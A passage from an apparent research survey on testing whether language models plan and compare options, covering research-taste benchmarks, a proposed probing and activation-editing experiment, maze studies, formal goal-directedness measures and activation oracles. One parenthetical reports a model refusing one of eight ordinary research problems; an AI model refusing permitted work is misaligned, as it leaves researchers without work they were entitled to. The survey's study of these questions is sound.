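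More thinking doesn't help if the deciding information isn't available yet. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected points from long software and research jobs where there were two possible directions and later work had shown which was better. They hid the later work and asked 14 models to choose. A model had to answer correctly with the options in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. The models averaged 62.3% when the job so far contained a decisive fact, but only 21.0% when the evidence came from substantial later work. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol its largest reasoning budget instead of its smallest changed its score by 0.2 points, and it reasoned longest on the questions that needed later work. In a real job, an agent might do better on such questions by stopping to run a quick check, which this test didn't allow.

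### Choosing which experiments to run

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests what models do when they can run such checks. Here the check is an experiment, which serves the same purpose as the courier's call about the mountain road.

The models under test work on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each model acts as the Researcher, which decides what experiments to run and draws conclusions from them. A separate Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back, so that the Researcher's programming skill doesn't decide the result. Each run has 40 hours on one H100, a processor for AI work, and five days in total. The Researcher's thinking time doesn't count towards the 40 hours.

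The main measure compares how much computing time two researchers need to reach the same score. If an expert needs 40 hours and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight problems and results differ enormously between them. (Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight.)

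By this measure, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

Models were still worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores vary when nothing has changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 seldom repeated an experiment. It also put several training runs into one experiment and rarely cancelled one partway, although cancelling hopeless-looking runs would have saved time. The model otherwise chose experiments well, but it had weak control over what to examine and when to stop.

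Choosing experiments well also depends on predicting their results, because an experiment with a predictable outcome isn't worth running. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess, which repeats the last score, and the limit set by random variation.

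In TasteVal the model proposes the experiments, but the Coder runs them and a program scores the results, so the model doesn't have to simulate anything. The model chooses which result to submit and can cancel an experiment, but the run ends when time runs out. The researchers set the goal and supplied an accurate measure of progress. When they withheld this measure on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems the fall could be due to chance, and the experts had worked with the measure available. In almost every run, the model built its own test set to replace the missing score.

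TasteVal measures how well a model chooses experiments, but it doesn't show how the model chooses them. The model might compare the likely value of several experiments, or it might have learned from research papers what people usually try next. TasteVal's results give some support to the second explanation, since most of the more successful submissions combined known methods, and none of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a new method.

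Another of their tests hints at explicit control. They did not let Opus 5.0 sit idle while an experiment ran until it had written at least 200,000 tokens. Under this rule, it often predicted a numerical result in advance and listed conditions for cancelling the experiment. Its efficiency was 1.38 times as high as before, but the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

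## How to test for comparison of options inside a model

TasteVal couldn't show whether a model picks an experiment by comparing several or by recalling what researchers usually try. The couplet studies left the same doubt about "rabbit" and "habit". To resolve this doubt, researchers need a choice whose options have known values, and a way to change the value of an option the model doesn't choose. The experiment described next is a proposal, but researchers have tried parts of it on other tasks.

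### Two roads

Suppose a prompt describes a courier who can leave town by the north road or the south road. Each road has a toll partway along and a payment at the end. The model has to name the better road without writing any reasoning first.

| Version | North: toll, payment, total | South: toll, payment, total | Better road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 9, 7 | 1, 5, 4 | north |
| Payments swapped | 2, 5, 3 | 1, 9, 8 | south |
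| Higher toll in the north | 6, 9, 3 | 1, 5, 4 | south |

The numbers come early in the prompt, followed by a paragraph about the weather and then the courier's goal and the question. The weather paragraph is the same in every version, so any difference between versions in its hidden states must come from the numbers.

Without the third version, a model could find the largest payment and trace the road back from it. This is deduction from a goal, and it doesn't require assessing the other road. The place names and numbers should be new in each prompt so the model can't have memorised the answer. The roads should also be short, because models that answered immediately could look only a few steps ahead on star graphs.

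If the model's choices follow the totals, the experiment has three more steps.

1. **Read both roads.** Researchers train probes on the weather paragraph to predict each road's total, including the total of the road that the model doesn't take.
2. **Change the unused road.** In the original version, the model picks north for 7 and leaves south at 4. Researchers raise the represented total for south to 6, then to 8. A model that compares totals should stay with north at 6 and switch at 8. On a map where north is worth only 5, 6 should be enough.
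3. **Change the goal.** Raising the total for south should attract a courier who wants to earn as much as possible, put off one who wants to earn as little as possible, and make no difference to one who only wants to arrive early.

The prompt gives the map before the goal so that the hidden states over the map are the same for every goal. Any scoring that depends on the goal must then happen after the map. If the model computes totals only after the goal appears, researchers can instead edit its representations of the payments.

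### What the results would mean

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The choice stays the same when the payments swap places | A memorised answer, or a fixed preference such as always going north |
| The choice follows the swap, but editing the total for south does nothing | A shared cause: the numbers in the prompt produce both the readable total and the choice, by separate paths |
| The edit favours south under every goal | The edit makes the word "south" more likely without changing a value |
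| The choice flips at the right total, and the effect reverses with the goal | The model compares the roads by value |

The second result is ambiguous, because the edit may have missed the place where the model uses the total. Hidden states can also contain useful information that never reaches the output. Huang and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether proposed answers to planning questions were valid. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' own judgments. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on correct labels, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

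A probe might only be detecting the model's uncertainty about the next word. To check this, researchers could collect maps where the model gives "north" a 99% probability, with south worth 1 on some maps and 5 on others. If the probe can still distinguish the two groups, it is detecting more than the probability of "south".

The last result would be good evidence of the first four signs on this task, but it would not show how the model computed the totals. To test for value backup, researchers could edit the represented toll on the south road and see whether the represented total changes in later layers. If it doesn't, the model may evaluate a whole road at once using a learned rule. The prompt also gives the model both options. A harder version would list only the links between towns, so that the model had to find the roads itself.

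### The closest experiment so far

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) came fairly close to this design in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, move through mazes written as text, one step at a time. Some mazes had two equally short routes to the goal, with a key on one of them but no door to open. The model picked up the key in 67% of its attempts. If the key had no effect, the model should take each route about half the time, unless something else about the maze favours one. In other mazes with a useless key, 75% of the model's wrong moves went towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. Changing the goal should expose this kind of fixed preference.

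They also trained a small network to read the model's next ten moves from its hidden states, all at once. Before the model had reasoned, this decoder got the first five moves entirely right in 7.3% of mazes. Random guessing would be right in 0.1%, but that is easy to beat because routes often run straight for several squares. After the model had reasoned, the decoder predicted the first move more accurately (66% instead of 42%) but long sequences less accurately.

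Another probe reconstructed the maze. It located the player and the goal roughly, but was less reliable about walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many errors come from a faulty internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. That may be so, but in an open maze two of the four moves usually bring the player closer to the goal, so a move that is wrong for the real goal will often be right for a misplaced one by chance.

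When they tried activation patching, editing one layer at the positions where they had trained the probes didn't change the moves. Replacing the activations at every layer at once did, but only at the maze's tokens or at the last token before the move. Replacing every layer at the maze's tokens is much like showing the model a different maze, so it doesn't reveal where the model keeps a plan. With the two roads, an edit to one layer could likewise have no effect even if the model does compare them.

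### Checks on the probes and the edits

A flexible probe can score well by memorising its training labels, as Ma and Rui note. To measure this, researchers can shuffle the totals among the maps and retrain the probe. If it fits the shuffled totals as well as the real ones, only its accuracy on new maps is informative. As another check, Arghal and colleagues varied the decoder's size. A decoder that solved the mazes itself should have improved as it grew, but theirs did not improve consistently.

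In the two-road task, a linear probe can subtract the toll from the payment, so it could produce the total even if the model never computed it. Researchers could make this harder by having each total depend on a product, such as a payment multiplied by the chance that the road is open.

Edits can also put the model into a state that no text would produce. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) steered Qwen 3 32B towards talking like a pirate. At a strength of 0.15 the text hardly changed, and at 1.0 the model wrote only a string of 4s. If the courier's choice flips in a state like that, the flip is weak evidence that the model compares options. It is safer to copy the edit from a real run with a different payment, keep the hidden state at its usual length, and check that the model can still answer an unrelated question, such as one about the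 weather.

A random direction of the same length gives a baseline for the size of the effect. But most random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions do very little, so this control is easy to pass. A stricter control would change the total of a third road that starts in another town, an edit with the same kind of content that should not affect the choice. Huang and colleagues did something similar with text. A false list of reachable states lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B by 22.8 percentage points compared with no list, while irrelevant text of the same length made no difference.

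Researchers should also try the whole procedure on networks they already understand. In the Sokoban network, it should show that editing the path channels changes the route, and that the network doesn't compare routes by length. In a small network trained to always take the road with the lower toll, it should show no comparison of totals. If the procedure gives the wrong result on either network, its results on language models will be weak evidence.

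### Measuring goal-directedness from outside

Swapping the payments doesn't require access to hidden states, and there is a body of theory about what such swaps can show. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. The chance of getting the cheese by choosing right is

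$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

and choosing left gives 0.30. If the cheese is usually on the left instead, with $q = 0.1$, these figures change places. A mouse that learns of the change and starts going left is responding to the consequences of its actions. Kenton and colleagues give algorithms that use such experiments to work out which variables in a system are decisions and which are objectives, and prove them correct under certain assumptions.

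A thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, though its designer would have built it differently had they known about the change. For the same reason, a trained policy with fixed weights usually doesn't count as an agent by itself, while the policy together with its training process does. Language models are less clear-cut, because the change can be described in a prompt. But a learned rule that takes the payments as inputs could pass the test in the same way.

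MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the question into one of degree. They ask how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal. For a single decision among $n$ actions, the measure is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the actual behaviour, and $\pi_\beta$ is a model of an agent that favours actions with high expected utility $U$, more strongly as $\beta$ grows. Suppose a mouse that can see the cheese goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction of this behaviour has an average log probability of −0.50, and a coin toss has −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69. So does one that always runs away from it, because the measure counts any systematic effect on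 the outcome.

In a small grid world with a cliff, the score fell towards zero as MacDermott and colleagues made the policy more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. They warn that the score depends heavily on which outcomes are measured. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score when the outcomes are its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. They suggest applying the measure to goals defined over a network's hidden states, which would bring it closer to the two-road test.

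A low score on a task can also mean that the system lacks the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate skill from its use:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0}$$

Here $R$ is the model's average result, $R_0$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_c$ is what the model could achieve if it fully used the abilities it shows on separate subtasks. For example, if towers built at random average 15 cm, the model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and its actual towers average 17 cm, the model scores two-thirds.

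In one set of tasks, eight models built towers from blocks whose heights they could only measure imprecisely. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and went ahead with a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

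These models date from early 2025 or earlier, and the study left out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's responses. A low score may also reflect another trained goal, such as keeping answers short. Still, the method would help explain failures on the two roads by showing whether a model can work out each total when asked but doesn't use the totals when it chooses.

Arghal and colleagues cite *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), which makes the more general objection that behavioural measures have trouble with underspecified or coarse goals, with uncertainty, and with several agents acting at once. The two-road task avoids most of these problems because it has one courier, exact payments and a stated goal, but these features also make it unlike much of the work people give to language models.

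### Asking another model what the hidden states mean

Finding the right representation to edit is slow. A model that answers questions about another model's hidden states might speed this up. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built one by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. The copy receives hidden states at placeholder tokens, followed by a question in ordinary language. Its training included answering questions about hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicting the words before or after the given states.

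In a test on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. But the oracle often guessed, because it hadn't been trained to express uncertainty.

One could ask such an oracle what the courier would have earned on the south road, but it might reconstruct the prompt from the hidden states and work out the answer itself. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion, and tested for it by giving a model word problems that were either complete or missing a fact, such as one about a pool's floor area that omitted its length and width. They then gave the oracle the hidden states from neutral phrases that appeared in the model's reasoning on both versions, so that the tokens were identical and only the context differed. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53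 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. A later version of the study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, adds that an oracle is itself a capable language model and can sometimes answer from its own knowledge.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) improved the training, mainly with questions about what a model would write next that are hard to answer from the text so far. The score on its benchmark, where zero means guessing, rose from 0.244 to 0.435, but the oracle still often made things up. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the oracle was asked ten times and at least eight answers agreed, the shared answer was right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases reached that level of agreement. Agreement may be less reliable on the two roads, because an oracle that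 guesses from context could make the same guess every time.

The method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to change a planned rhyme has an advantage here, because it trains the description to contain enough information to rebuild the hidden state. In a toy setting, they edited a description to change which responses Claude Opus 4.6 represented as likely to earn a reward, which is close to changing the represented value of an option. Claims that recur in their descriptions over several neighbouring tokens are more often true. Decoders like these could suggest which representations to edit, but the evidence that a model compares options would have to come from the edit itself.

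### The decision to keep looking

Meta-level control, the fifth sign, is the hardest to test because researchers have to find out what makes a search continue or stop. The problem of the courier who doesn't know whether the mountain road is open is a suitable task, because checking the road can change the courier's choice when the second job pays 9 but not when it pays 3.

Another proposed test has the model write out its reasoning on many such problems. At the end of each paragraph, a probe predicts whether the model will keep examining the same job, switch to the other, or settle on an answer. The probe must do better than a predictor that sees only the text. Researchers then compare cases where the road is equally uncertain but the second job pays either 9 or 3. A signal for the value of further checking should be strong when the second job pays 9 and weak when it pays 3, while a signal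 for doubt or difficulty should be about the same in both cases.

Researchers would then edit the signal. Raising it should make the model examine more, and lowering it should make the model settle sooner, without directly favouring either job. Models often settle on an answer well before they stop writing, so the amount of text is a poor measure of when they settle. To find out when the model settles, researchers could insert a corrected payment at different points in the reasoning and see whether it still changes the choice. They could also state a price for each check. If the signal controls the search, a higher price should weaken it and make the model stop earlier.

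Evidence on backtracking suggests that such a signal may be hard to find. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle, at about 2,300 points in a model's reasoning, why the model was about to backtrack. Only about 10% of the answers were both correct and specific, and about 5% remained after the researchers removed cases that a model could answer from the preceding text. Bauer and colleagues got better answers from the same kind of oracle by giving it more hidden states. Its average correctness score rose from 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token to 2.10 with the last 50, which was higher than Qwen3-8B scored from the full text. The reason for backtracking may therefore be spread over many tokens, so an edit at one position could easily miss it.

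The Sokoban network would again be a sensible place to start, because it often paces before it begins a level. Researchers could give it levels with two equally good routes, so that more computation can't improve the result. If it paces just as long there as on levels where one route is a dead end, the mechanism that makes it pace probably tracks conflict between paths rather than the value of further search.
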